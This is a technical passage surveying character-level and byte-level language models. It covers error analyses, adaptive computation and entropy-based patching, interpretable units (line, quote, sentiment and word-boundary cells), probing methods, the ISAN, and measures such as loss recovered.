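The shares also depend on the order of the oracles, as Karpathy and colleagues acknowledge. They tried to start with the errors that seemed easiest to fix. For example, an error in a rare name that appeared a page earlier counts as a repeated-string error because that oracle comes before the one for rare words, but it would count as a rare-word error if the order were reversed.

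The local oracle removes an error if any one of nine n-gram models was right, but a real program would have to choose among their predictions before seeing the next character. Better use of the last nine characters would therefore probably fix fewer than 18% of the errors.

### What a larger network improved

Karpathy and colleagues repeated the analysis with an LSTM of 50,000 parameters. It made 184,000 errors, 44,000 more than the best LSTM, which had about 26 times as many parameters. Of the extra errors, 36,000 were local, 5,000 had no clear pattern, and 3,000 were spread over the remaining types. Karpathy and colleagues concluded that the additional parameters had reduced local errors and almost no others, and that further progress might need new designs.

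The method makes this result look more clear-cut than it is. The local oracle is applied first, so it also removes errors that another oracle could have removed. The error count also leaves out improvements below the 0.5 threshold. If the larger network raised the probability of a word's first letter from 0.05 to 0.2, the letter takes 2 fewer bits but still counts as an error. And both networks trained on the same 2.6 million characters, so the larger one saw no more examples of rare words.

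Later models have reduced more than local errors. Pagnoni and colleagues found that the predictions of their 100-million-parameter transformer became much more certain when a text repeated itself, as multiple-choice questions often do. This disrupted their method for dividing up text, described below, so for their largest run they cleared this transformer's context at every line break.

Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *When the next byte's type is fixed*, trained byte-level models of about 1, 12 and 50 million parameters on web pages and worked solutions to maths problems. In these solutions, the final answer usually repeats the last number before it. The table shows how often the models predicted the entire number correctly, given the true text before it.

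| Parameters | Final answers | Results of calculations | BPB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.0% | 4.4% | 2.09 |
| 12 million | 46.6% | 5.8% | 1.66 |
| 50 million | 59.9% | 20.7% | 1.42 |

N-gram counts help little with copying or arithmetic, because the numbers change from problem to problem. The larger models therefore got better at both, as well as at spelling. But the models differed in more than size, since the largest was trained on about eleven times as much text as the smallest and some training settings changed.

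These models are also transformers, so their progress is consistent with the suggestion that LSTMs needed a new design. The 2015 result is best read as a finding about small LSTMs trained on one novel. It does not show that larger models in general improve only on local errors.

### Varying the amount of computation

An ordinary recurrent network does the same amount of computation at every character, even though some characters are much harder to predict than others. *Variable Computation in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Jernite, Grave and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of "The prime minister". After "The prime", extra computation could help a network predict the next word, but after "The prime min" the remaining letters are almost certain.

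Jernite and colleagues added a small scheduler to a recurrent network. At each character, the scheduler uses the hidden state and the new input to compute a number m between 0 and 1. The network then updates the first m × D of the D numbers in its hidden state and copies the rest unchanged. The computation per step is proportional to (m × D)², so updating half the state takes a quarter of the computation. The network at first learned to update everything at every step, so they added a penalty for moving m away from a target value.

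On text8, a GRU with this scheduler scored 1.69 BPC, matching an ordinary 512-unit GRU while using about 40% of the operations. An ordinary 1,024-unit GRU scored better, at 1.58, but needed far more computation. On the Penn Treebank, a smaller English collection, the GRU with the scheduler matched the ordinary one at 1.42 BPC with less than half the operations.

The units that change only when m is high did so about once per word. In some examples, computation also peaked between parts of a word, as in "long-stand-ing" and the German "Um-welt-freund-lich", although the training text did not mark these parts. Jernite and colleagues show this in plots of selected words and do not count how often the peaks match such boundaries.

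### Dividing text where the next byte is uncertain

Other researchers use uncertainty to divide the text. *Efficient Transformers with Dynamic Token Pooling* (2022) describes transformers that combine neighbouring characters into groups of varying length. In one version, the network learns to place boundaries at sudden rises in the entropy of its predictions. On text8 and most of the other datasets tested, transformers with groups of varying length predicted better than those with no groups or fixed-size ones.

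Pagnoni and colleagues, mostly at Meta, applied a similar idea to much larger models. Their Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) divides text into groups of bytes called patches. It works as follows:

1. A small byte-level model reads the text and computes the entropy of its prediction for each next byte.
2. If the entropy is above a chosen threshold, a new patch begins at that byte.
3. A small encoder turns the bytes of each patch into one set of numbers.
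4. A large transformer runs once per patch, and a small decoder uses its output to predict the individual bytes.

The rule uses entropy because it has to work while the model is generating text, before the next byte and its surprisal are known. In "George R.R. Martin", the "G" is one patch and the rest of the name is another, so the large transformer runs only twice.

A BLT with 8 billion parameters averaged 61.1% on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming, compared with 60.0% for a token model of the Llama 3 design trained with the same amount of computation. A version of BLT that started patches only after spaces and similar characters averaged 58.0%. Its patches were also longer, so it ran the large transformer less often, which makes it hard to tell how much of the difference comes from where the patches begin. *Fast Byte Latent Transformer* (2026) keeps the entropy rule,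 with patches of about four bytes.

H-Net, from *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025), learns where to place boundaries while learning to predict text, rather than using an entropy rule. With one level of grouping, it placed most boundaries at spaces. With two levels, the lower one also placed boundaries at the first few characters of words. Training for prediction alone therefore led the network to group text into units close to words.

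Neitemeier, Serra and colleagues (2026), in *SOMBRERO*, tested whether boundaries work better at bytes that are hard to predict. They divided the average surprisal at the boundaries by the average over all bytes, a ratio they call boundary enrichment. Random placement gives about 1. Their design, SOMBRERO, modifies H-Net and adds a training term that favours boundaries at bytes with high surprisal.

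| Model | Boundary enrichment | BPB |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary at every fifth byte | 1.00 | 0.889 |
| H-Net, about 1 billion parameters | 1.19 | 0.670 |
| SOMBRERO, about 1 billion parameters | 3.04 | 0.657 |
| H-Net, 2.2 billion parameters | 2.00 | 0.613 |
| SOMBRERO, 2.2 billion parameters | 3.13 | 0.613 |

The smaller H-Net improves on fixed boundaries by 0.219 BPB, although its enrichment is only slightly above 1. Most of its advantage must therefore come from something other than placing boundaries at hard bytes, such as keeping words together. Adding only the new training term to H-Net raised the enrichment to 2.77 and improved the score by another 0.006 BPB. At the larger size, the two designs score the same even though SOMBRERO places its boundaries at much harder bytes. Neitemeier and colleagues suspect that stronger encoders and decoders make exact boundary placement less important.

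In most patch-based models, the bytes inside a patch have to rely on the large transformer's output from the previous patch. In *Scratchpad Patching*, Zheng, Bashlovkina and colleagues (2026) ran the large transformer again inside a patch whenever the entropy of the next byte exceeded a threshold, so the patch boundaries alone no longer determined where it ran. With this addition, a model that cut the text every 8 bytes scored 0.844 BPB on ordinary language, compared with 0.853 for a model that processed every byte separately. On code it did slightly worse, at 0.348 against 0.345.

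The differences between methods of placing boundaries also became much smaller. This suggests that entropy is useful mainly for deciding when to run the large transformer, and that the patches do not have to match words.

### Numbers that are hard to calculate

Places where extra computation would help do not always have high entropy. After "16 − 3 − 4 =", the next byte is almost certainly a digit, so the entropy is at most about log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, even if the model assigns all ten digits equal probability. The start of an ordinary word can have higher entropy because more letters are possible.

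This became a problem when Vera Zúñiga (2026, *Easy to anticipate, hard to compute*) limited a BLT with 1 billion parameters to starting patches at about 10% of bytes, which required an entropy threshold of about 3.36 bits. Only 16% of the calculated results in a set of school maths problems started a patch, and the model predicted 19% of the results correctly. Starting a patch after every equals sign, with the same total number of patches, raised accuracy to 52%.

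Replacing "=" with "is" made a following digit less certain, and the share of calculated values that started a patch rose from 19% to 66%. The problem also shrinks when the model can use more patches. When 20% of bytes started a patch, the entropy rule started one at 89% of the calculated values. By default, about 25% of bytes in this text start a patch.

In the follow-up paper, Vera Zúñiga replaced the entropy rule with a table that starts patches after byte pairs that often precede new values, such as pairs ending in "=" or "$". At 50 million parameters, the model with the table predicted 57.5% of the calculated results correctly, compared with 20.7% with the entropy rule. But the table model's overall score was slightly worse, at 1.446 BPB against 1.416.

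## Readable units inside character-level models

An LSTM predicts line breaks and distant closing braces so well that it must keep some record of the current line and of open code blocks. Researchers have found parts of this record in single units, whose values they can follow by eye along a line of text.

### Ways of finding a unit

The simplest method is to colour each character of a passage by the value of one unit. *NeuroX* (2018), which describes a toolkit for analysing neurons, recommends these pictures because they raise questions that a researcher would not otherwise have thought to test. The toolkit also lists the words that a unit responds to most strongly.

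A picture of a unit's activations covers only a few passages, usually hand-picked. A unit whose activation is high inside every quotation shown may also have high activation inside brackets elsewhere. Lists of a unit's strongest activations leave out the moderate values it has most of the time.

Calculations can cover far more text than a person can inspect. *Increasing the Interpretability of Recurrent Neural Networks Using Hidden Markov Models* (Krakovna and Doshi-Velez, 2016) trained decision trees to predict a single unit's value from yes-or-no questions about the preceding characters. A researcher can also label each position in a text, for example with 1 at the end of a word and 0 elsewhere, and look for the unit whose values correlate best with the labels. This method only finds properties that the researcher thought to label.

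A probe usually reads the whole hidden state, so it can pick up information that is spread over hundreds of units and would not show up in any visualization. But a powerful probe may learn to compute a property that the network does not represent. If the state contains the last few letters of a word, the probe could learn that "-ed" often marks a verb, even if the network does not distinguish verbs from other words. Simple probes and control models reduce this problem.

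To test whether a network uses a unit, researchers overwrite the unit's value and see how the network's predictions change. This test also needs a control, because almost any damage to a network makes its predictions worse. *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (2020) describes such a control for a word-level LSTM with 650 hidden units. The researchers disabled groups of 9 and 10 units that they thought had special roles, then disabled the same number of random units, and compared how the probability of the correct word changed in each case. A unit may matter even if overwriting it changes nothing, because other units may carry the same information.

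### Cells for lines, quotations and code

Karpathy and colleagues coloured text by the values of individual memory cells in their best LSTMs. One cell tracks position in the line, starting at a high value and falling slowly with each character until the next line break. Other cells switch on inside quotation marks, inside the brackets after an "if" in C code, or inside comments. Another cell's value rises as the code is indented further.

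The quotation cell stayed on through a passage of about 230 characters, which is surprising because Karpathy and colleagues adjusted the network's weights by tracing each error back through at most 100 characters. An error at a closing quotation mark therefore could not directly teach the network to remember an opening mark 230 characters earlier. They suggest that the cell learned from shorter quotations and then also worked on longer ones. This is plausible, since an LSTM applies the same rule at every character, and a rule such as "keep this value until a closing mark" has no time limit.

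"Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks" also found cells whose forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, which lets a cell retain its value for long periods. To retain it for 230 characters without new input, however, the gate has to be very close to 1. After 230 steps, a cell with its forget gate at 0.99 has only 10% of its value left, while at 0.999 it has 79%. The quotation cell must either have a gate close to 0.999 or keep refreshing its value.

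Krakovna and Doshi-Velez credit Karpathy and colleagues with showing that people can interpret about 10% of an LSTM's memory cells by looking at coloured text. The 2015 paper by Karpathy and colleagues gives examples but no count. Any such percentage depends on which patterns the viewer recognises.

It also counts cells without measuring how many bits they save. A model that knows only how often line breaks occur in *War and Peace*, about once every 70 characters, needs about 0.11 bits per character to encode whether one comes next, so a perfect line counter could save no more than that. The best LSTM scores about 1.56 BPC on the novel, so this very readable cell can explain only a small part of how the network predicts.

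Some information is spread across several units. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez examined a small network of ten LSTM units, combined with a simpler statistical model and trained on Linux code. Most of the ten units tracked the characters that mark comments, so no single unit fully explained how the network handled them.

Other units respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes this observation from one possible explanation, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units. Each feature then corresponds to a direction, which is a weighted combination of units, and the directions are nearly at right angles to each other. Units can also be polysemantic without superposition, if the features don't line up with single units. In both cases, colouring a text by one unit shows a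 mixture of features.

### The sentiment unit

Radford and colleagues found a unit that tracks sentiment, which is more abstract than brackets. They trained a multiplicative LSTM with 4,096 units on 38 billion bytes of Amazon reviews, none of them labelled as positive or negative. One pass through the data took about a month, and the network reached 1.12 bits per byte.

To test whether the network had learned to represent sentiment anyway, they had it read reviews and used the final values of its memory cells as inputs to a simple classifier, with a penalty that pushed the classifier to rely on few inputs. One unit stood out among the inputs that mattered most. After the network read film reviews from IMDB, this unit's values formed two separate clusters, one for positive reviews and one for negative.

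| Classifier | Accuracy on IMDB reviews |
|---|---|
| Earlier classifier using runs of up to three words | 91.87% |
| Sentiment unit alone, with one threshold | 92.30% |
| All 4,096 units | 92.88% |
| Best published result at the time | 94.09% |

Radford and colleagues then had the network generate reviews while they held the unit at +1 or −1. With the unit at +1, one review began "Best hammock ever!" With the unit at −1, another included "A waste of time and money." Some of the negative reviews also contained praise. Radford and colleagues suggest this may be because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

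The generated reviews, unlike the classifier's accuracy, are evidence that the network uses the unit. But Radford and colleagues judged the effect by reading samples, and they did not report the effect of fixing other units. They also did not measure the score without the unit, so we don't know how much the unit contributes to the 1.12 bits per byte.

"Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment" suggests that the network learned to track sentiment because sentiment helps predict the rest of a review. An unhappy customer is more likely to write "disappointed", for example, so a record of the sentiment can save bits on many later words. Why the network stored so much of this information in one unit is an open question. The paper mentions that an LSTM's gates act on each memory cell separately, which may encourage the network to keep a feature in a single cell.

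### Is sentiment in one place?

Radford and colleagues concluded that the sentiment unit contained almost all of the network's information about sentiment, because using all the units instead of that one improved accuracy by only 0.58 percentage points. This does not follow, since the other 4,095 units could also contain much of the same information.

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, found that other units also carry information about sentiment. Removing the sentiment unit from the classifier's inputs made little difference and sometimes improved the results. A classifier that used 100 random units did better than one that used only the sentiment unit. The sentiment unit is enough to classify most reviews, but it isn't necessary. This does not contradict the experiment with generated reviews, because Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit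 from a separate classifier and not from the network's own predictions.

Radford and colleagues noticed that their method did less well on whole documents than on sentences, and thought the network was focusing on the last few sentences. Donnelly and Roegiest later used specially constructed examples to confirm that the network's final state is particularly sensitive to the end of a text. The unit is better described as a running estimate of the sentiment of recent text than of the whole review.

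The network also had trouble with other kinds of reviews. On 598,000 business reviews from Yelp, the accuracy of the classifier using all units levelled off after about ten labelled examples and reached 95.22%. A simple classifier based on common runs of up to five words did slightly better, at 95.64%. Radford and colleagues point out that business reviews discuss things such as hospitality and location, which product reviews rarely mention.

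Later research on large language models has looked for sentiment in combinations of units. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that a single direction captures most of the sentiment information in a range of models, and that intervening on it affects their performance on sentiment tasks. *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?* (2026) reports that disabling neurons associated with emotions and rhetorical devices in all layers did more damage than disabling them only in the top, middle or bottom layers, although the top layers mattered most. These results suggest that models commonly learn to represent sentiment when they learn to predict text, but the concentration of sentiment in one unit may be peculiar to Radford and colleagues' network.

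### A unit for the ends of words

Kementchedjhieva and Lopez studied a much smaller network, an LSTM with 256 units trained on about seven million characters of English Wikipedia. They could recognise a pattern in about 40 of the units, or 16%. One unit responded to closing punctuation, and another to places where the ending "-ion" was likely to come next, such as after "concentra" or "accommoda".

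A third unit, which Kementchedjhieva and Lopez call the word unit, peaked at the ends of words. It also peaked after "it" in "its" and after "according" in "accordingly". They think the unit is more likely to be marking the end of a familiar string than predicting a space. It did not peak at a closing bracket, where a space usually follows, and its correlation with the probability of a space was only 0.08. They did not overwrite the unit, so its effect on the network's predictions is unknown.

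They then tested whether the network also recognises morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words, such as "drink" and "-ing". They trained a probe to mark the boundaries between morphemes and measured its F1 score. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of real boundaries that the probe finds and the share of its predicted boundaries that are real.

| Type of boundary | Example | F1 |
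|---|---|---|
| Inside a word, where a shorter word could end | drink+ing | 68.9 |
| Inside a word, where no shorter word could end | dis+like | 27.6 |
| At the actual end of a word | | 90.9 |

The network seems to have learned where words end and applied this to dividing words into parts. This would also explain mistakes such as dividing "antenna" after "ant". English suits this approach because many of its endings attach to complete words. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez expect character-level models to have more difficulty with languages where endings do this less often.

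Some of these results may be due to the probe, an LSTM whose own memory let it combine information from several characters. Running the same probe on an untrained network would have shown how much the probe could learn by itself.

Another of their experiments used the network's own predictions. English endings tend to attach to particular types of word, such as "-ment" to verbs and "-hood" to nouns. The researchers collected invented words from the network's output, such as "underspire" and "cosmony", and calculated the probability the network assigned to each of 19 endings after them. Eleven endings were most probable after the correct type of word, whereas random choice among nouns, verbs and adjectives would give about six. The ending "-ment" was more than twice as probable after verbs as after nouns or adjectives.

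Kementchedjhieva and Lopez used another probe on the same network to classify invented words as nouns, verbs or adjectives. When the probe classed an invented word as a verb, the network was also more likely to predict certain verb endings, so the experiment links the information a probe can extract to the network's predictions.

The ending "-ion" was an exception. It attaches to verbs, but the network assigned it a higher probability after nouns. In the training text, stems such as "populat" appeared about twice as often with "-ion" as without it, so the network may have treated the stems as nouns.

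Kementchedjhieva and Lopez caution that other character-level models may not have such a clear word unit. Even models with the same design can learn differently from different starting weights.

### Learning words without spaces

A network trained on text with spaces may have a word unit only because spaces are so common. To rule out this explanation, Hahn and Baroni deleted the spaces from Wikipedia text in English, German and Italian. They kept the punctuation and trained an LSTM and a plain recurrent network on each language.

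They trained one of their probes to distinguish nouns from verbs. They chose 500 nouns and 500 verbs with the same ending, such as the German noun "Westen" (west) and verb "stehen" (to stand), so that the probe couldn't rely on the ending. The probe was a linear classifier trained on only 20 words and tested on the rest. They repeated this with 100 different selections of training words.

Spelling could still provide clues, so they trained an autoencoder, a network that reads single words without context and learns to spell them out again. They also tested a word-level LSTM for comparison.

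| Network | German | Italian |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Autoencoder | 65.1% | 82.8% |
| Plain recurrent network | 82.0% | 91.9% |
| LSTM | 89.0% | 95.0% |
| Word-level LSTM, only words in its vocabulary | 97.4% | 96.0% |
| Word-level LSTM, all words | 53.5% | 62.5% |

The autoencoder shows how well the probe can do from spelling alone. In Italian it reaches 82.8% that way, which makes the LSTM's 95.0% less impressive. The German result is stronger evidence that the LSTM learned about nouns and verbs from context, because the autoencoder does much worse there.

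A harder test used German plurals. Hahn and Baroni trained the probe to separate singular from plural using nouns that add "-n", "-s" or "-e", then tested it on nouns that change only a vowel, such as "Apfel" and "Äpfel" (apple and apples). With the LSTM, accuracy was 71.5% on new nouns of the types used in training and 60.8% on the vowel changes. With the autoencoder, accuracy on the vowel changes was 51.9%. The LSTM seems to represent plurals in a somewhat general way, but the representation depends heavily on how a plural is formed.

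They also tested grammar without a probe, by comparing the probabilities a network gave correct and incorrect phrases of the same length. In German, the networks had to choose between "der", "die" and "das" before "sehr rote Baum" (very red tree). When the noun came right after the article, a control that counted which article most often came before the same words did about as well as the LSTM. With an adjective in between, the control fell to chance, while the LSTM could still often choose correctly. In a similar Italian test, the LSTM was right 93.1% of the time, the plain recurrent network 79.2% and the word-level LSTM 97.4%.

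The probes cannot show that the LSTM uses what it has learned about grammar when it predicts text, but these tests do. This knowledge can therefore lower its BPC.

Finally, Hahn and Baroni looked for units that mark the ends of words. The best LSTM unit correlated with word endings at 0.58 in English, 0.69 in German and 0.57 in Italian. The text had no spaces, so these units could not have developed to predict spaces. Finding such units in three languages also makes it less likely that the earlier word unit was a coincidence.

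These units seem to track the ends of familiar strings, which are often words but can also be shorter or longer. The German unit divided "Hauptaufgabe" (main task) into "haupt", "auf" and "gabe", and it often missed the boundary inside common phrases such as "bis zu" (up to).

### Does a lower score mean richer structure?

On text without spaces, Hahn and Baroni's LSTMs had better scores than their plain recurrent networks, and the probes also did better with them.

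| Language | BPC, LSTM | BPC, plain network | Noun–verb probe, LSTM | Noun–verb probe, plain network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1.51 | 1.83 | 89.0% | 82.0% |
| Italian | 1.47 | 1.97 | 95.0% | 91.9% |

In English, the LSTM scored 1.62 BPC and the plain network 2.08. The networks were also tested on filling a gap in a sentence with one of five words. After training on similar novels, the LSTM chose the right word 59.0% of the time. The plain network got 24.0%, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

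The better predictor therefore did better on these tests, but its lower BPC may not be the reason. An LSTM has gates that help it remember earlier text, which could improve both its predictions and its test results. Hahn and Baroni also stopped all training after 72 hours and warn that the networks may have been at different stages of learning by then. The difference in BPC is also larger in Italian than in German, but the difference in probe results is smaller, perhaps because the Italian results were already close to 100%.

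Puri and colleagues provide a better comparison, because most of their networks had the same design. They trained multiplicative LSTMs with 4,096 units on Amazon reviews and mainly varied the batch size and learning rate. They trained a classifier on each network's final state to recognise sentiment in sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) and in IMDB reviews. The table groups their results by BPC and includes Radford and colleagues' network, which they used as a baseline.

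| BPC | Networks | Accuracy on SST | Accuracy on IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.038 (8,192 units) | 1 | 93.8% | not reported |
| 1.090–1.122 | 11 | 89.0–91.9% | 91.0–92.8% |
| 1.130–1.175 | 7 | 87.3–90.1% | 89.6–91.4% |
| 1.218–1.280 | 4 | 78.3–87.1% | 77.6–87.9% |
| 1.380–1.476 | 2 | 65.4–75.2% | 67.3–74.8% |

Across the whole range, networks with a lower BPC clearly represent sentiment in a form that is easier for a classifier to use. Among the better networks, small differences in BPC are a poor guide to sentiment accuracy. The network at 1.090 BPC reached 90.6% on SST, but Radford and colleagues' network reached 91.9% with a higher BPC of 1.12. Puri and colleagues give one result for each training setting, so some of these small differences may be due to chance.

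Even larger differences in accuracy can occur with small differences in BPC. One network scored 1.254 BPC and had 85.1% accuracy on SST, while another scored 1.275 BPC and had 78.3% accuracy. They were trained with very different learning rates, which may have affected both how they represented sentiment and how well they predicted text.

The network with 8,192 units had the lowest BPC and the highest accuracy. But it also gave the classifier twice as many inputs, which could have improved accuracy by itself. Limiting the classifier to 4,096 of these units would help separate the effect of the extra inputs from that of the lower BPC.

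Models with the same score can also differ in internal structure. The larger versions of H-Net and SOMBRERO tied in BPB but divided text at different kinds of bytes.

*Character Eyes* (Pinter, Marone and Eisenstein, 2019) found a similar mismatch in networks trained to label parts of speech. Each network read words one character at a time with an LSTM of 128 units. The paper measured how much each unit's average activity revealed about a word's part of speech, then added up the results for all the units. The total was 71.0 for Tamil and 8.4 for Hindi, but the Tamil network labelled only 87.6% of words correctly, compared with 94.9% for the Hindi one. The languages and training texts differ, so this is not a direct test. Still, a network whose units clearly distinguish parts of speech does not necessarily label them more accurately.

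### What a probe can read and what a person can read

The results for sentiment and for nouns and verbs come from probes that use the whole hidden state, so they do not show whether a person could find the same information by looking at one unit. For word boundaries, Hahn and Baroni compared a classifier that sets a threshold on the best single unit with one that uses the whole hidden state. The table gives the F1 scores for both.

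| Language | One unit, LSTM | One unit, plain network | Whole state, LSTM | Whole state, plain network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 87.7 | 65.6 | 93.0 | 90.5 |
| German | 86.6 | 70.4 | 91.9 | 85.0 |
| Italian | 85.6 | 71.3 | 92.2 | 91.5 |

In English, a probe can find word boundaries almost as well in the plain network as in the LSTM. When the probe uses only the best unit, it does 22 points worse in the plain network. The plain network has much of the same information but spreads it over many units, so someone colouring text by a single unit would see the word boundaries far less clearly.

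The gap between the LSTM and the plain network was wider on a harder test. Hahn and Baroni used equal numbers of word boundaries and other positions, and tested the classifiers only on words that had not appeared in their training examples. Given a network's whole state, the classifiers reached 90.0% accuracy in English for the LSTM and 76.8% for the plain network. Some of the plain network's success on ordinary text may therefore have come from recognising particular words.

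In German, the LSTM's best unit scored slightly higher on this test than its whole state, with 80.8% against 79.7%. The whole state includes that unit, so the probe trained on the whole state must have used the information poorly. That probe had to learn roughly a thousand weights from 1,000 examples. A probe can therefore score low because it had too little data, even when the information is there.

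The LSTM has both the lower BPC and the clearer boundary unit, but its gates could explain the clear unit even if its lower BPC played no part. A more direct test would be to save one LSTM at several points during training and measure its BPC each time, along with how well its best single unit and its whole state identify boundaries. If the whole state improved as BPC fell while the best unit stayed the same, better prediction would be adding information to the network without making it easier for a person to read.

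## The cost in bits of a model or an explanation people can follow

Researchers can design a network to be readable before they train it, or train an ordinary network and then replace part of it with a simpler description. Both approaches usually make the predictions worse, and the increase in BPC measures how much worse.

### The Input Switched Affine Network

Foerster and colleagues took the first approach with their Input Switched Affine Network (ISAN). It has a separate matrix W and a separate list of numbers b, called a bias, for each character in the alphabet. When the network reads the character xₜ, it multiplies the hidden state h by that character's matrix and adds that character's bias:

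hₜ = W(xₜ) hₜ₋₁ + b(xₜ)

A final matrix R and bias r, which are the same for all characters, turn the hidden state into one score for each possible next character:

scoresₜ = R hₜ + r

The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. An ordinary recurrent network also passes each new state through a nonlinear function, such as one that squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. The effect of a character then depends on what was already in the state. The ISAN leaves this step out, so its state after three characters is a plain sum:

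h₃ = b(x₃) + W(x₃) b(x₂) + W(x₃) W(x₂) b(x₁) + W(x₃) W(x₂) W(x₁) h₀

The last term comes from the starting state h₀, and each other term comes from one character. Multiplying a character's term by R gives that character's exact contribution to the scores. This contribution depends on the character and on the characters after it, whose matrices multiply its term, but not on anything before it.

In one example, the network predicts whether "annual reve" continues with "n", for "revenue", or "r", for "reverse". The contributions from "reve" alone favour "r", but those from "annual" favour "n" strongly enough to outweigh them.

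The scores add up, but the probabilities do not. Softmax raises e to the power of each score, so adding to a score multiplies the odds:

p(n) ÷ p(r) = e^(score of n − score of r)

As an invented example, suppose "annual" adds 2 more to the score of "n" than to the score of "r". This multiplies the odds of "n" over "r" by e², about 7.4, whatever the other characters contribute.

Adding up the contributions of a word's characters also gives the contribution of the whole word. When the network predicted the letters of "than" in one passage, the earlier words "was" and "higher" both made large contributions.

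### What the ISAN gives up

On text8, the ISAN's disadvantage disappears as the networks get larger. The table gives BPC on the test text.

| Parameters | LSTM | Plain recurrent network | ISAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 1.85 | 1.88 | 1.92 |
| 320,000 | 1.68 | 1.69 | 1.71 |
| 1.28 million | 1.59 | 1.59 | 1.58 |

The ISAN divides its parameters among 27 matrices, so with 80,000 parameters it has room for only about 50 hidden units, compared with 216 in the largest version.

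The ISAN matched an LSTM of 1.28 million parameters, but the best networks of the time did better. The multiplicative LSTM had already reached 1.27 BPC on text8 in 2016. The ISAN also fell behind an ordinary LSTM of similar size on the much larger Billion Word Benchmark, where it scored 1.36 BPC with 41 million parameters and the LSTM scored 1.1 with 44 million, a difference of almost a quarter. Some of this gap may come from the set-up, because Foerster and colleagues tuned these networks by hand, as training took so long, and gave the ISAN a reduced set of 70 input symbols.

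They also tested how much the switching matters. A linear network that used the same matrix for every character scored 3.1 BPC on text8, however large they made it. Adding a nonlinear output stage improved this to 2.15, still much worse than the ISAN. Giving each character its own matrix therefore accounts for much of the ISAN's performance.

This also limits the design to small alphabets. When Foerster and colleagues treated each pair of characters as one symbol, the ISAN needed 729 matrices. With 1.3 million parameters, it took 3.55 bits per pair, or 1.78 per character, while an LSTM of the same size took 3.40 bits per pair.

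### Is an exact sum an explanation?

The ISAN's contributions are exact, but one character's contribution can also contain information about later characters. In one test, Foerster and colleagues kept only the contribution of the space before the current word and set all the others to zero. More than three letters into a word, the median surprisal was still below 1 bit. The space alone does not reveal which word follows it. Its contribution helps predict the word because the matrices of all the later letters have multiplied it.

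The sum is also long. With 100 characters of context, it has 100 contributions to each of 27 scores, or 2,700 numbers, compared with 216 in the hidden state it explains. Leaving out distant characters shortens the sum, and the network's predictions improved quickly as the available context grew from 0 to 10 characters and then levelled off. But even with ten characters, the sum has 270 numbers, which is still more than the hidden state has.

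Foerster and colleagues fully explained an ISAN trained on a much simpler task. The network had 35 units and learned to count how deeply two kinds of brackets were nested, up to a depth of five, and to report each count one step late. Because the network is linear, they could rewrite its state in different coordinates without changing what it computes. In the new coordinates, the network stores each count as a single 1 in a row of zeros. The matrix for an opening bracket shifts the 1 along by one place, and the matrix for a closing bracket shifts it back. The network uses only 24 of its 35 dimensions.

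This explanation is short and also describes how the network would handle more kinds of brackets or deeper nesting. The ISAN's simple arithmetic helped the researchers find it, but they still had to search, and they found no comparable rule for the network trained on text8.

### A hidden Markov model with an LSTM to fill the gaps

Another way to make a network readable is to have a simpler model do part of the prediction. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez used a hidden Markov model, which treats text as the output of a machine with a few hidden states. At each step, the machine produces a character and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. A person can inspect every state in a ten-state model and see which characters it tends to produce.

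They trained the hidden Markov model first, then a small LSTM whose output layer also received the probability of each hidden state, so the LSTM only had to learn what the simpler model missed. All the hybrids have ten hidden states. The paper gives log-likelihoods without a unit, but a rule in its training procedure takes exponentials of them, which suggests nats. The table converts them to BPC on that assumption.

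| LSTM units | Linux code, LSTM alone | Linux code, hybrid | Shakespeare, LSTM alone | Shakespeare, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.66 | 3.36 | 3.48 | 3.32 |
| 10 | 3.13 | 3.09 | 3.22 | 3.16 |
| 15 | 2.93 | 2.83 | 3.03 | 3.07 |
| 20 | 2.71 | 2.70 | 2.93 | 2.96 |

With five LSTM units, adding the hidden Markov model lowers bits per character on Linux code by 0.30. With 20 units it lowers them by 0.01, and on Shakespeare the hybrid is slightly worse than the LSTM alone. Training the two parts together gives a better result on Shakespeare, 2.84 bits per character with 20 units, but a worse one on Linux code.

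The comparison also favours the hybrids, because a hidden Markov model with ten states and about 100 symbols adds roughly 1,000 parameters. That is a large addition to an LSTM with five units.

Including the readable part therefore raises BPC little, if at all, here, but that part also explains less as the LSTM improves. All these networks are tiny. The best LSTM that Karpathy and colleagues trained on Linux code scored about 1.21 BPC, and at that level a ten-state model would probably contribute almost nothing.

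In the combined model trained on Shakespeare, one state of the hidden Markov model picked out some of the vowels, while the LSTM's states showed no such pattern. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez suggest that the LSTM did not learn the pattern because the hidden Markov model already had.

In the first version of their paper, they also tried to summarise a trained LSTM by fitting a hidden Markov model with 20 states to the LSTM's hidden states. On Shakespeare, this summary lost most of the LSTM's predictive ability and predicted the next character less well than a hidden Markov model trained directly on the text.

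### Loss recovered

Loss recovered measures how much of a network's predictive ability survives when an explanation replaces part of it. Researchers run the network on the same text three times:

1. They run the original network.
2. They run it with one part ablated, for example with all of that part's outputs set to zero.
3. They run it with the part's outputs replaced by the values that the explanation predicts.

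The score compares the three losses:

loss recovered = (ablated − substituted) ÷ (ablated − original)

Suppose a character-level model scores 1.20 BPC. It scores 2.20 with one part ablated, and 1.30 with the explanation in place of that part. The ablation raises the loss by 1.00 bit per character and the explanation recovers 0.90 of that, so the loss recovered is 90%.

The missing 0.10 bits can still matter. On text8, increasing an LSTM from 320,000 to 1.28 million parameters lowered its score from 1.68 to 1.59 bits per character, an improvement of 0.09. An explanation that recovers 90% of the loss in this example therefore worsens the score about as much as removing three quarters of such a network's parameters.

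The percentage also depends on how much damage the ablation does. In the table, only that damage varies, and the original and substituted scores are the same as in the example.

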